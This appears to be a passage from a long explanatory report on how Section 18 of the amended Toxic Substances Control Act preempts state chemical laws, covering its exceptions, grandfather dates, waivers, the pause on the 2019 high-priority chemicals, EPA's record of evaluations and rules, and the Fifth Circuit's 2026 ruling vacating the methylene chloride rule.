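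It is also unclear whether a state can cite a danger EPA did not study to restrict a use EPA did study. Suppose EPA regulates a solvent to protect factory workers' lungs, and a state bans the same factory use because the solvent kills fish. In EDF's account, states can still act on "uses or risks" that EPA did not consider, which would allow the ban. A manufacturer would presumably reply that EPA had dealt with the use and that the state's reason for banning it does not matter. EPA's *Frequent Questions* page on the 2016 law offers only a "general and preliminary interpretation" of Section 18 and notes that the agency does not rule on whether particular state laws survive, so the courts would have to decide.

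EPA therefore decides how much state law to displace each time it decides which of a chemical's uses and exposures to study. K&L Gates advised companies in 2016 to follow these choices closely. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* describes the 2025 proposal as EPA's third attempt since 2016 to set its procedures for risk evaluations. The Biden administration's version required EPA to evaluate a chemical as a whole. The 2025 proposal would let EPA leave out uses and exposures that are unlikely to cause an unreasonable risk, and EPA planned to make it final in April 2026.

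Under the proposal, states could still regulate any use that EPA leaves out of an evaluation. But EPA would also judge each use separately instead of the chemical as a whole, and each finding of no unreasonable risk would bar states from regulating that use. Under the Biden approach, one dangerous use was enough for EPA to find that the whole chemical presented an unreasonable risk, and state restrictions were not preempted until EPA issued a rule. For manufacturers, a narrow evaluation spares the omitted uses from federal scrutiny but leaves them open to regulation by all fifty states.

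EPA sees a "reasonable argument" that a rule based on one of its pre-2016 risk assessments would leave state restrictions in force. It had completed assessments of some uses of a few chemicals, including the solvents TCE, NMP and methylene chloride, and the 2016 law let it write rules based on them without starting again. But Section 18 ties the override to the scope of a "risk evaluation" made under the new procedures, which an old assessment is not.

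### What Section 18 spares

Some kinds of state rules survive even where EPA has taken final action on the same use of the same chemical. Lawmakers gave different reasons for sparing each kind, and most of the exceptions have limits.

A state may adopt and enforce a rule identical to EPA's, but its penalties may not be harsher than EPA's. If both governments punish the same violation, their combined fines may not exceed the federal maximum. K&L Gates warned its clients that state regulators would interpret their copies of a rule independently and might enforce them more aggressively than EPA. The public benefits because a state can keep enforcing the standard in its own courts when EPA has little money for enforcement or little interest in it.

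States may also require companies to report, monitor or disclose information about a chemical, unless a federal requirement already covers it. In their statement, the Democratic negotiators interpreted this exception broadly, to include requirements to warn the public and to label products with their risks and advice on reducing exposure. On that reading, a state that can no longer ban a chemical can still make its manufacturer tell customers that it may cause cancer, and some manufacturers will change a product's ingredients rather than print the warning.

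The 2016 law also spares rules that a state adopts under another federal law. These include many state pollution rules, because states carry out federal statutes such as the Clean Air Act.

The 2016 law generally spares rules that states adopt under their own air, water and waste laws. A rule loses this protection if it restricts the making, processing, distribution or use of a chemical and also conflicts with EPA's action. It conflicts if it addresses the same hazards and uses in an inconsistent way, or if obeying it would mean breaking the federal rule. For example, a limit on how much solvent a factory may release into a river would normally survive, but a ban on using the solvent, adopted under a clean-water law, might not.

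This exception suggests a way around the override. *Omnipresent Chemicals* (McDonald, 2019), a law student's article on PFAS, argues that states worried about preemption should look beyond restrictions on manufacturing, and examines water regulation as one alternative. This advice suits PFAS particularly well, because American companies no longer make the two best-known PFAS and people take these chemicals in mostly through food and drinking water, so a ban on making them would achieve little. It is less useful for chemicals in household products, since drinking water rules don't protect a child who breathes dust from a treated carpet.

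The last exception covers lawsuits. Nothing in TSCA prevents an injured person from suing under state law for negligence, a defective product, a failure to warn or any other theory, and compliance with EPA's rules does not decide such a case for either side. The negotiators took particular care to rule out implied preemption. Their statement names a case they wanted to guard against, *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety standard blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag. They also described the warnings EPA can require as "minimum" warnings, so that a company could not use the federal label as a defense. Rules that EPA issued before the 2016 law keep whatever effect they had under the old clause, a response to concern that the new law might otherwise protect companies from liability for harm done by PCBs.

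Section 18 also preserves state statutes that create "a penalty for a criminal conduct", which is in tension with the rule that EPA's final action overrides a state "criminal penalty" restricting a chemical. Presumably a state may still prosecute a manager who recklessly poisons workers but may not make it a crime to sell a solvent that EPA has cleared.

### The two grandfather dates

Besides the exceptions above, which protect certain kinds of state rule, two grandfather clauses protect rules because of their age. These clauses matter most to the states that regulated early.

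One clause lets a state keep enforcing any action it took on a specific chemical before April 22, 2016. New York's ban on the flame retardant TRIS in products for young children, for example, would stand even if EPA found that use safe. The clause doesn't protect later restrictions. If New York extended its ban to furniture next year, the extension would be overridden if EPA took final action on TRIS in furniture.

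The other clause protects whatever a state does under a law that was already in effect on August 31, 2003. EPA points out that the clause sets no cutoff date for the state's action, and concludes that it covers rules a state has not yet written. The Democratic negotiators said the same in their statement, which refers to requirements imposed "now or in the future". California can therefore keep adding chemicals to its Proposition 65 list indefinitely, including any that EPA has just found to pose no unreasonable risk.

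EPA also reads the clause as independent of the other exceptions. If a state bans the use of a solvent under its clean-water law, the ban might conflict with EPA's rule and so lose the exception for water rules. The ban would still survive if the clean-water law dates from before September 2003.

### Why Congress chose those dates

The April 2016 cutoff seems to reflect the timing of the negotiations, since successive drafts had moved it later. Setting it near the end of the process preserved nearly everything states had done, while leaving them no chance to rush through new bans once they had seen the final text.

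The 2003 date protected particular laws without naming them. EDF called it "an indirect way" of preserving Proposition 65 and Massachusetts' Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires large users of toxic chemicals to report their use and plan to reduce it. The drafters probably borrowed the date from the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which used August 31, 2003 as the cutoff for sparing state warning requirements, including Proposition 65. By the summer of 2015 the exemption was not much in dispute, since the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that both the House and Senate bills exempted such long-standing laws.

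Proposition 65 depends on the 2003 clause less than its defenders' efforts suggest. Its main requirement is a warning, and the exception for information duties already protects most state warnings. But that exception does not apply where federal law already requires the same information, so if EPA ordered its own warning on a chemical, California's would depend on the 2003 clause. The clause matters more for older state laws that restrict chemicals outright, because no other exception would reliably protect new bans adopted under them.

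The clause also extends beyond chemical laws and beyond the two states it was written for. Any state with a broad public health or environmental statute from before September 2003 could try to base new chemical rules on it. Section 18 does not settle what happens if the state has amended the statute since then. A state relying on powers it added in 2010 would have a weak claim, while one that had only raised the fines would have a strong one.

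### Who gained and who lost

California and Massachusetts gained most, because their older programs can keep expanding regardless of what EPA does. States that had banned individual chemicals before April 2016 kept those bans but gained no power to add to them. Most states with chemical laws were in this position, because a law on a single chemical or type of product seldom gives a state agency continuing authority to regulate others.

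The 2016 law most clearly limits newer state programs that review many chemicals and can restrict any of them. California's Safer Consumer Products regulations, its 2013 rules on finding safer substitutes, are too recent for the 2003 clause, and the 2016 clause protects only the action the state had already taken on specific chemicals. K&L Gates described a case that arose within weeks of the law's passage. On July 15, 2016, California published draft regulations on two flame retardants, TDCPP and TCEP, in children's foam-padded sleeping products. Manufacturers would have had to withdraw the products from the state or study alternatives, and California could then have banned the chemicals. New York had already restricted chemicals in the same TRIS family, and its ban was permanently protected. California's proposal came less than three months after the cutoff, so it would last only until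 EPA, which was already assessing both chemicals, took final action on the same uses.

States that had no chemical program by 2016 lost more, though what they lost was future authority. Any rule they adopt now will give way wherever EPA takes final action, unless it fits one of the exceptions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York opposed the bill partly for this reason. She told the Senate that it would significantly limit the states' right to set their own standards "from this day forward", and argued that federal law should be a floor. Boxer also preferred a floor but accepted the bill because she could not get one.

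Manufacturers had asked for a single national market, but the 2016 law leaves in force the state rules already in place in April 2016 and lets Proposition 65 expand. It limits the growth of other state rules only for chemicals on which EPA has finished its work, and changes nothing about the state rules for chemicals EPA has not yet reached.

### Waivers after EPA has acted

A state that wants to go beyond EPA's final action can ask the agency for a waiver. EPA must refuse unless it determines that the state's request meets four conditions:

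- compelling conditions justify the waiver to protect health or the environment;
- the state's requirement would not unduly burden interstate commerce;
- complying with it would not break any federal law, rule or order;
- it addresses a risk that the state identified through the best available science, sound studies and the weight of the evidence.

Even then, EPA "may" grant the waiver but does not have to. It must grant one by formal rule, after public comment, and the EPA administrator cannot delegate the decision. EPA has 180 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, a state that applied to act during the temporary pause gets its waiver automatically, but a state that applied after final action can only sue. If EPA grants the waiver, any opponent has 60 days to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

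Boxer told the Senate that the negotiators had improved this waiver "to make it easier for States to act". EDF's guide describes the conditions as stricter than those in the old TSCA. Both may be right, since Boxer seems to have been comparing the final text with earlier drafts. EDF also counts the deadline as an improvement, since the old law had none.

K&L Gates doubted that the waiver would be feasible except in extraordinary circumstances, and found it unclear whether EPA could ever grant one to a state whose standard was stricter than EPA's own. A state would normally ask for a waiver because it thinks EPA's rule is too weak, but it would have to persuade the agency that had just concluded the rule removes the unreasonable risk. The state's best hope is probably to show that the national rule did not account for unusual local conditions, such as a cluster of factories beside a school.

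No state appears to have applied for a waiver. Section 18 requires EPA to publish an application for comment, and no such notice has turned up. This does not prove that the waiver is useless, because a state needs one only after EPA has taken final action on a chemical that the state also wants to restrict. States have also been slow to regulate even where they are free to. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that few states had written their own rules on the group of chemicals that they became free to regulate when EPA missed a deadline.

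### One solvent ban from start to finish

To see how the clauses fit together, suppose that in 2027 a state passes a law banning an industrial solvent for three uses: dry cleaning, stripping paint at home, and degreasing metal parts in factories. The law also requires manufacturers to report their annual sales of the solvent in the state and limits how much of it factories may release into rivers.

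In 2029 EPA starts a risk evaluation that covers paint stripping and degreasing but leaves out dry cleaning. The pause on new state restrictions does not affect this ban, because the state adopted it before the evaluation began. In 2032 EPA determines that home paint stripping presents no unreasonable risk and that degreasing does, because workers inhale the vapor. Its degreasing rule takes effect in 2034 and allows factories to keep using the solvent in sealed machines.

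| Part of the state's law | What EPA does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dry-cleaning use | Leaves the use out of its evaluation | Stays in force |
| Ban on home paint stripping | Finds no unreasonable risk in 2032 | Falls in 2032, with no federal restriction in its place |
| Ban on factory degreasing | Finds an unreasonable risk in 2032 and requires sealed machines in 2034 | Stays in force until 2034, then falls |
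| Annual sales reports | Requires no such report | Stays in force |
| Limit on releases into rivers | Sets no limit on releases | Stays in force |

The state keeps its whole ban for five years and the degreasing part for seven. Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption*, a practitioner's guide, estimates that a state restriction adopted before the pause could also stay in place for up to seven years while EPA completes its evaluation and rule.

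1,2-dichloroethane, which companies use mainly to make vinyl chloride and also as a solvent, is now in the middle of this sequence. EPA finished evaluating it on May 5, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that EPA found an unreasonable risk from workplace exposure in 15 uses, and none to consumers. EPA still has to write a rule, and states may restrict the 15 uses until it takes effect. The finding about consumers blocks a state only if EPA has formally determined that a use presents no unreasonable risk.

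The switch from state to federal protection in 2034 may also leave a gap. The state's degreasing ban ends when the federal rule takes effect, but factories may not have to comply with the federal rule until later, and nothing in Section 18 extends the state ban until then. TSCA calls for compliance as soon as practicable and allows up to five years after EPA issues the rule. The Democratic negotiators wrote that a five-year delay should be "the exception and not the norm". If EPA gives the factories three years to install sealed machines, workers whom the state ban had protected could breathe the vapor until 2037.

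The state could enforce its own copy of EPA's rule alongside the agency, but the copy would have to be identical, so it would probably need the same delay. The state could also ask for a waiver to keep its stricter ban. Injured workers could sue the manufacturer throughout. A lawsuit against EPA's rule might also restore the ban by striking the rule down, but that could take years. The Fifth Circuit decided *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, which has a 2024 docket number, on September 15, 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*).

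Almost none of this would matter if the state could rely on an older law. If its environmental agency had issued the same ban in 2027 under a toxic-substances statute from 1990, the 2003 clause would protect all three parts. The state could keep forbidding every use EPA studied, even if EPA cleared the solvent for all of them.

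## What happened to state rules while EPA reviewed a chemical?

In 2016 Congress created pause preemption, which temporarily bars states from adding new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while EPA evaluates it. It has applied only to the 20 chemicals that EPA designated as high-priority in December 2019. The pause on those chemicals began in late summer 2020 and ended no later than June 2023, before EPA had finished evaluating any of them. By October 2026 EPA had still not proposed a rule for any of the 20.

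### When the pause starts and stops

The pause begins only once EPA publishes the scope document for a chemical's risk evaluation. Before that, EPA announces that it is considering the chemical for high priority, then takes nine months to a year to collect information, propose a decision and hear comments. If it designates the chemical high priority, the risk evaluation begins at once, and EPA has six months under the U.S. Code to publish the scope document.

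A state therefore has up to six months after the designation to adopt a restriction, as three industry lawyers noted in Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights* (2017). It has at least 12 months' warning in total, because that much time must pass between EPA's first announcement and the scope document. If the state acts in time, it can enforce its restriction during the pause and afterwards, until EPA takes final action on the same use.

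The pause ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when the deadline for it expires, whichever comes first. The deadline is three years after designation, and EPA may extend it by up to six months. If the scope document is on time, the pause can last about two and a half years, or three with the full extension. After that, states can again adopt new restrictions and keep them until EPA's final action overrides them.

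The pause covers only the hazards, exposures and uses in the scope document. The exceptions in Section 18 also apply, but the one for state rules identical to EPA's doesn't help states at this stage because EPA has no rule for them to copy.

States can also use the pause to prepare. Section 18 forbids them to "establish" a restriction during that time, but they can still study a chemical and draft a rule. According to the 2017 article, the early steps of California's Safer Consumer Products program, such as the analysis of alternatives, might well count as information duties, which Section 18 exempts. If so, a state could complete most of the process during the pause and adopt the restriction when it ended.

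### The waiver that EPA must grant

A state that does not want to wait can ask for a waiver on easier terms than after final action. EPA must grant it if the state's concern about the chemical is based in peer-reviewed science, its rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce, and complying with the rule would not violate federal law. The state does not have to show compelling conditions or prove its case on the weight of the evidence.

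EPA must also grant a waiver, whatever the state's reasons, if the state had enacted a statute, or proposed or finalized an administrative rule, by a set deadline. That deadline is the publication of the scope document or 18 months after EPA began considering the chemical, whichever comes first. This mainly helps a state agency that had proposed a rule but not finished it when the pause began, since a finished restriction would not need a waiver.

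EPA has 110 days to decide on either kind of request. If it misses that deadline, the waiver takes effect ten days later, and opponents cannot challenge it in court. A waiver lasts until EPA publishes the evaluation.

In principle, then, a state with published studies supporting its rule could have acted within about four months. No state appears to have tried, so it is unclear how strictly EPA would have interpreted "undue burden on commerce". Manufacturers could argue that any ban in a large state imposes such a burden.

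### Reviews that trigger no pause

Section 18 pauses state action only on chemicals that EPA has designated as high priority. The first ten chemicals that EPA evaluated under the 2016 law did not go through that process, so states could restrict them while EPA reviewed them. Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question*, a short official presentation, takes this view, and the wording of the statute supports it. The 2017 article assumed that the pause would apply to methylene chloride, one of the ten, and concluded that it would block new California restrictions on most uses of the chemical.

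New York limited 1,4-dioxane to trace amounts in household cleaning and personal care products from the end of 2022. The pause could not have stopped this, because 1,4-dioxane was another of the exempt first ten chemicals. But *Pause or Play* (Clark and Gotting, 2022), a presentation by lawyers for industry clients, argued that EPA had already overridden the limits for uses such as dish soap and laundry detergent by finding those uses safe. At the time, EPA was redoing the first ten evaluations to withdraw such findings.

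The pause does not apply to evaluations that manufacturers request, whether or not the chemical is on EPA's Work Plan. Among these requests, EPA must give preference to chemicals whose state restrictions could significantly affect interstate commerce, health or the environment. A manufacturer worried about state rules can thus improve its chances of a federal evaluation, and perhaps of a lasting override, but it gets no relief from those rules during the review. Manufacturers requested evaluations of DIDP and DINP, two plastic softeners. EPA began evaluating them in the same month as the 2019 group, but states remained free to restrict them.

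EPA's older assessments do not trigger the pause either. Washington's presentation lists four flame retardants that EPA had begun to review before the 2016 law and concludes that the state could still act on all four.

### The 20 chemicals EPA designated in 2019

Five of the 20 chemicals are phthalates, which make plastic flexible, and three are flame retardants. Most of the others are solvents or industrial raw materials, including formaldehyde and 1,3-butadiene. The dates below come from the statute's deadlines and from EPA's *High-Priority Substance Designations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2019), *Final Scopes of the Risk Evaluations* (2020), and *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, a status table the agency updated on October 22, 2026.

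| Date | Event | Could states adopt new restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| March 21, 2019 | EPA begins considering the 20 chemicals | Yes |
| December 20, 2019 | EPA designates them and begins the evaluations | Yes |
| June 20, 2020 | Scope documents fall due | Yes, because EPA is late |
| August to September 4, 2020 | EPA completes the scope documents and announces them in the Federal Register | No, from this point |
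| December 20, 2022 | Three-year deadline for the evaluations | Yes, unless EPA extended the deadline |
| June 20, 2023 | Latest possible deadline, with a six-month extension | Yes |
| September 2024 | EPA finishes its first evaluation, of the flame retardant TCEP | Yes |
| October 22, 2026 | EPA has finished ten of the 20 and proposed no rules | Yes |

States had about 17 months between EPA's first announcement and the pause. The pause then lasted about 27 months if it ended at the three-year mark, or about 33 if EPA used the extension. The later end date is the safer assumption. By December 5, 2026, states had been free again for 41 to 47 months, longer than the pause itself.

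Even if EPA had met its deadlines, there would have been a gap of about two years between the pause and the lasting override, because EPA has that long to issue a final rule after finishing an evaluation. For the 2019 group, the gap is already much longer. EPA finished the TCEP evaluation in September 2024, so a final rule would ordinarily have been due in September 2026. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), EPA expected to issue only a proposed rule in December 2026.

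EPA announced its risk evaluations for five phthalates on January 6, 2026, so final rules are due in about January 2028 (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates*, 2026). A state that restricted one of the phthalates in July 2023, just after the latest date the pause could have ended, could expect to keep its restriction for at least four and a half years.

The evaluation of TPP, a flame retardant, has progressed least. EPA finished the scope document in August 2020, and the status table showed no further stage by October 2026. A court order requires EPA to complete the evaluations of TPP and nine other chemicals in the group by December 31, 2026. The order followed a lawsuit by environmental justice and health groups over 22 late evaluations (Earthjustice, *Health and Environmental Justice Advocates Sue EPA to Force Action*). Those evidently covered the 20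 designated chemicals and the two that manufacturers had nominated. EPA has previously asked the court for more time on individual chemicals.

### The deadline that EPA missed

Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that a missed deadline had left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. The deadline was almost certainly the one for evaluating the 2019 group. The article is about delays in EPA's risk analyses, and a missed deadline lifts a pause only if it is the deadline for evaluation. No chemicals outside the 2019 group have ever been under a pause.

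EPA was also late with several rules by then, but those delays fit the description less well. A late rule gives states no new freedom, because they can already act once EPA publishes the evaluation. The overdue rules also covered only about ten chemicals.

If this is right, the pause had lapsed for all 20 chemicals by June 2023 at the latest, about three years before the article. When the article appeared, EPA had completed ten of the evaluations, and it had finished the most recent, on 1,2-dichloroethane, two days earlier. Completing an evaluation late does not restart the pause, so states could restrict those ten chemicals too.

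### What the states did

In July 2022, while the pause was still in force, Clark and Gotting gave their clients two examples of state action they thought it affected.

New York had passed a ban, effective January 1, 2024, on the flame retardant TBBPA in mattresses, upholstered furniture, televisions and monitors. That was at least six months after the pause ended, so the pause never interfered with enforcement. The ban may still have been invalid, because Section 18 forbids a state to establish a restriction during the pause, and New York seems to have done so, even though the restriction would apply only later. The statute does not specify whether such a law stays void or becomes enforceable once the pause ends. New York could remove the doubt by passing the ban again.

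Washington State was further from a decision. Its Safer Products for Washington program was reviewing three flame retardants and three phthalates from the 2019 group, and Clark and Gotting expected restrictions on products such as vinyl flooring and foam. The program kept working on these chemicals during the pause, as Section 18 allows.

Clark and Gotting did not claim to list every state measure, but their two examples involve only six of the 20 chemicals, all six found in consumer products. Most state chemical laws cover such products, and states seldom pass laws about substances used mainly in factories. So the pause probably restrained states on only some of the 20.

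There is no clear case of a state rushing a restriction through before the scope documents appeared, or dropping one because of the pause. The chance to rush came in the spring of 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short because of the Covid-19 pandemic. A state agency may also have set a draft aside with little public trace.

Enforcing the pause is up to companies, and Clark and Gotting describe two ways to do it. A company can sue to have the state law struck down, or wait until the state enforces the law and raise preemption as a defense. A lawsuit could easily outlast a pause of less than three years, so companies have little reason to sue. No court appears to have ruled on the pause.

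States were also slow to act after the pause. Roughly three years after they became free to regulate these chemicals, few had written rules for them, Bloomberg Government reported.

### The five chemicals EPA designated in 2024

EPA designated five more high-priority chemicals in December 2024: vinyl chloride, acetaldehyde, acrylonitrile, benzenamine and MBOCA, a polyurethane hardener. Final scope documents were due by June 2025. By October 2026 EPA had published no final documents and only one draft, for vinyl chloride, so states could still restrict all five chemicals.

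The later EPA publishes the scope documents, the shorter the pause, because the evaluation deadline runs from the designation. That deadline is December 2027, or June 2028 with the extension. If EPA published the documents in January 2027, the pause would last between 11 and 17 months. If it published none before the deadline, there would be no pause.

The evaluations are likely to be late as well. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA has given companies until May 2027 to hand over their existing health and safety studies on these chemicals. That is only seven months before the three-year deadline.

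The delay affects states that are still drafting rules differently. The cutoff for an automatic right to a waiver passed in June 2025, 18 months after EPA began considering the chemicals in December 2023. A state that proposes a rule now must finish it before the scope document appears, or else apply for a waiver on the strength of its science or wait for the pause to end.

### Was the pause worth having?

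The main argument for the pause is that two governments should not study the same chemical at the same time and reach different answers. Few states can afford such studies. A manufacturer can also fairly complain if it must change a product to satisfy one state and then change it again to meet the later federal rule. The industry also still makes its older argument about a patchwork of state laws, as in *Sarah Amick Comments on TSCA and Federal and State Chemical Regulations* (2026), which quotes a lawyer at the firm Wiley.

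These benefits depend on EPA finishing its work, and it did not finish in time for the 2019 group. When the pause ended, states had no federal evaluation to rely on, and the first came at least 15 months later. Manufacturers got more than two years without new state restrictions on these chemicals, but not the single national standard that was supposed to follow. According to Holland & Knight, Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law, has said that chemicals do not move through the process predictably, which leaves industry with less certainty.

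For more than two years, most states could not adopt new limits on the uses EPA was studying for the 2019 group of chemicals, and EPA adopted none under TSCA. Before the law passed, Senator Whitehouse called this kind of interval a "death zone," and Congress shortened it but did not eliminate it. EPA has since found an unreasonable risk from all ten chemicals it has finished evaluating.

The practical loss was probably smaller than this suggests. If the pause had been holding back many state rules, more of them should have appeared after it ended. Neither the states nor the federal government has moved quickly on most of the chemicals in this group. EWG's *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) argues that states can often move faster than the federal government, which is true for some products.

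The prospect of a lasting override may discourage states from regulating, because a legislature has less reason to spend time on a ban that EPA could replace with something weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Fewer Chemical Bans Foreseen in EPA's Coming Risk Control Rules* (2026) reports that the agency's next rules will probably ban fewer uses than its earlier ones. The shortage of state rules could also reflect a lack of money or interest, and the record does not show which of these mattered most. Still, nearly 350 state legislators have asked Congress to preserve state authority over chemicals, according to *State authority under threat* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group Safer States.

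Freedhoff blames the law's troubles on poor execution, especially a lack of funding, rather than on preemption itself. This reasonably explains why the evaluations were late, but it is a weaker defense of the pause, which took effect before anyone could know whether EPA would finish on time. States lost their authority in 2020, after EPA had published only a scope document. When EPA fell behind, they could get it back early only by applying for a waiver.

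The fixed end date protected states from a longer loss of power. Under the 2013 Senate bill, which set no firm deadline for EPA, states would have lost the power to restrict all 20 chemicals when EPA designated them in December 2019. Nearly seven years later, they would still not have it back, and there would be no federal rule.

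## Has EPA delivered the protection that preemption was traded for?

Ten years after the 2016 law, EPA has finished evaluating 22 chemicals and has issued final rules on five. On September 15, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down one of those rules, which covered methylene chloride, a solvent that can kill within minutes and is used in paint strippers and adhesives. The law's preemption clauses have no expiry date, but they have overridden little state law so far, because lasting preemption depends on EPA finishing its evaluations and rules.

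### The count after ten years

EPA met the law's deadlines for starting work but did much worse at finishing it. It began evaluating ten chemicals in December 2016 and designated 20 more in December 2019. The first ten evaluations were due in December 2019. *EPA Projects It Will Meet Deadline for First 10 Risk Evaluations* (2018), a news item from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reported that EPA still expected to meet that date. Even with the longest extension the law allows, the evaluations were due by June 2020, and by then EPA had finished only one, of methylene chloride. It finished the other nine by January 2021 and completed no more until September 2024.

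These counts come from EPA's status table of October 22, 2026, adjusted for the Fifth Circuit's ruling:

| Group | Chemicals | Evaluations finished | Finished by the latest legal date | Final rules issued | Rules still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten, begun in 2016 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| High-priority chemicals designated in 2019 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations that manufacturers requested | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
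| High-priority chemicals designated in 2024 | 5 | 0 | Not yet due | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

EPA issued the five rules, on asbestos, methylene chloride, carbon tetrachloride, perchloroethylene (PCE) and trichloroethylene (TCE), 39 to 49 months after the evaluations, against a normal deadline of two years. It has proposed rules for three more of the first ten chemicals, but not for the other two, the flame retardant HBCD and the solvent 1,4-dioxane. A supplement that EPA added to its 1,4-dioxane evaluation in November 2024 partly explains the delay on that chemical. EPA has never issued a final rule for 17 of the chemicals it has evaluated, and methylene chloride now lacks one too.

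EPA has also fallen behind in choosing the next chemicals to evaluate. By its own account, it must begin another evaluation each time it completes one for a high-priority chemical. It has completed ten such evaluations since September 2024, but its table lists only five newer additions. At 22 evaluations per decade, assessing the 1,000 or so chemicals that most needed it in 2015 would take more than four centuries. EPA worked faster in 2025, finishing eight evaluations, but even at that rate the work would take more than a hundred years.

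EPA has issued some other restrictions under the law. Its *Regulation of Chemicals under Section 6(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists a March 2019 rule on methylene chloride in consumer paint removers and December 2020 rules on five chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Congress let EPA regulate those five without a full risk evaluation. According to the National Law Review, the first two broad restrictions under the new law, apart from the 2019 rule, came only in 2024 and covered asbestos and methylene chloride.

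Still, this is far more than EPA did before. It restricted no existing chemicals under its main TSCA power in the 25 years before the 2015 hearing. One of its 2024 rules banned TCE, the solvent that contaminated the water in Woburn, Massachusetts.

EPA may weaken some of the four surviving rules. *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case* (Borst, 2026) reported that the agency is reconsidering the TCE ban. The United Steelworkers had sued because it thought the rule too weak. In March 2026 it dropped the suit to concentrate on the revision (Bloomberg Law, *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA’s Revision*, 2026). EPA also told the Fifth Circuit that it would propose a revised PCE rule in the summer of 2026 and finish it in 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer*, 2026). EPA's October status table showed no such proposal.

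### Twelve years on one solvent

Methylene chloride shows how long it takes to turn a known danger into a binding rule, and how easily the rule can be lost. The body converts the solvent into carbon monoxide, which can cut off oxygen to the heart. EPA identified at least 85 deaths from short-term exposure between 1980 and 2018, more than 80 percent of them among people using it at work. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for the States of New York, Connecticut, Hawai‘i, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts* (2025) describes a South Carolina case in which two workers went to check on a colleague who was using a paint remover. All three died, and three emergency responders needed hospital treatment.

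EPA published an assessment of the solvent's use in paint stripping in 2014 and proposed restrictions in January 2017. Its 2019 rule covered only consumer paint removers. The Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance challenged the rule, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, denied its petition in 2021.

Meanwhile EPA was evaluating the chemical's other uses under the new procedures. In June 2020, during President Trump's first term, it found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of 53 uses and cleared the other six. Several states sued over the six clearances. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let EPA take the clearances back to reconsider them. In November 2022, under President Biden, EPA replaced its separate findings with a single finding that methylene chloride as a whole presents an unreasonable risk.

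The final rule, issued in May 2024, banned 40 of the 53 uses, including all consumer uses, and allowed the other 13 under strict workplace controls. It therefore restricted every use, including the six that EPA had cleared in 2020. Two small companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, challenged the rule together with the American Chemistry Council, which had asked Congress for a stronger EPA in 2009. The environmental group Sierra Club challenged it as too weak.

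EPA's position then changed with the administration. In May 2025 it told the court it would no longer defend two positions from its brief, one of which was the finding on the chemical as a whole (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025)). The other evidently concerned protective equipment, since Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) describes a hearing the next month at which the judges asked about positions EPA had dropped. In November 2025 EPA gave some companies more time to comply with the rule (*Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025)).

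### What the Fifth Circuit decided

The court ruled unanimously for the companies and against the Sierra Club. It cancelled both the 2024 rule and the risk finding behind it, and sent them back to EPA (Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). This was the first court test of a rule EPA issued under the 2016 law's requirement that it evaluate chemicals and restrict the dangerous ones.

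Jones (2026) gives the court's main reasons in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. The court held that EPA must decide whether each use of a chemical presents an unreasonable risk and may not make one finding for the whole chemical. It also held that EPA had too little evidence to assume workers wear no protective equipment, an assumption that conflicted with EPA's past practice and federal workplace standards. It read the law as allowing EPA to restrict a chemical only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk.

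The court also examined EPA's exposure limits for the 13 permitted uses. EPA allowed an average of 2 parts per million over eight hours, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long allowed 25. For short exposures, EPA's limit was 16 parts per million and OSHA's was 125. The court questioned whether EPA had shown why it needed limits so much lower.

In their brief, the states had defended the finding on the whole chemical mainly from the wording of TSCA. The law requires EPA to decide whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk, and it treats that decision as a single action that people can challenge in court. It mentions exemptions for a "specific condition of use" only for the later stage, when EPA writes its rule. The companies argued that the law's repeated references to conditions of use required a separate finding for each. Both readings are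 plausible. By the time of the hearing, EPA had stopped defending its own reading.

Bergeson, whose law firm advises chemical companies, expects the ruling to affect EPA's whole program because the court applied a stricter evidence standard than most federal agencies face. EPA must support its actions under TSCA with substantial evidence and may not play down information in its files without a strong reason. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement that the same court relied on in its 1991 asbestos ruling, but the court's demand for a close fit between each risk and its remedy could bring back part of that burden on EPA.

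### What happens to preemption when a court cancels the rule

EPA's methylene chloride rule had overridden state restrictions on the same uses since it took effect in mid-2024. Section 18 does not specify what happens if a court vacates such a rule. The natural reading is that the override ends too, because it applies only where EPA has a rule in effect or has formally cleared a use. The court cancelled the risk finding along with the rule, which left EPA with no current decision on the chemical as a whole.

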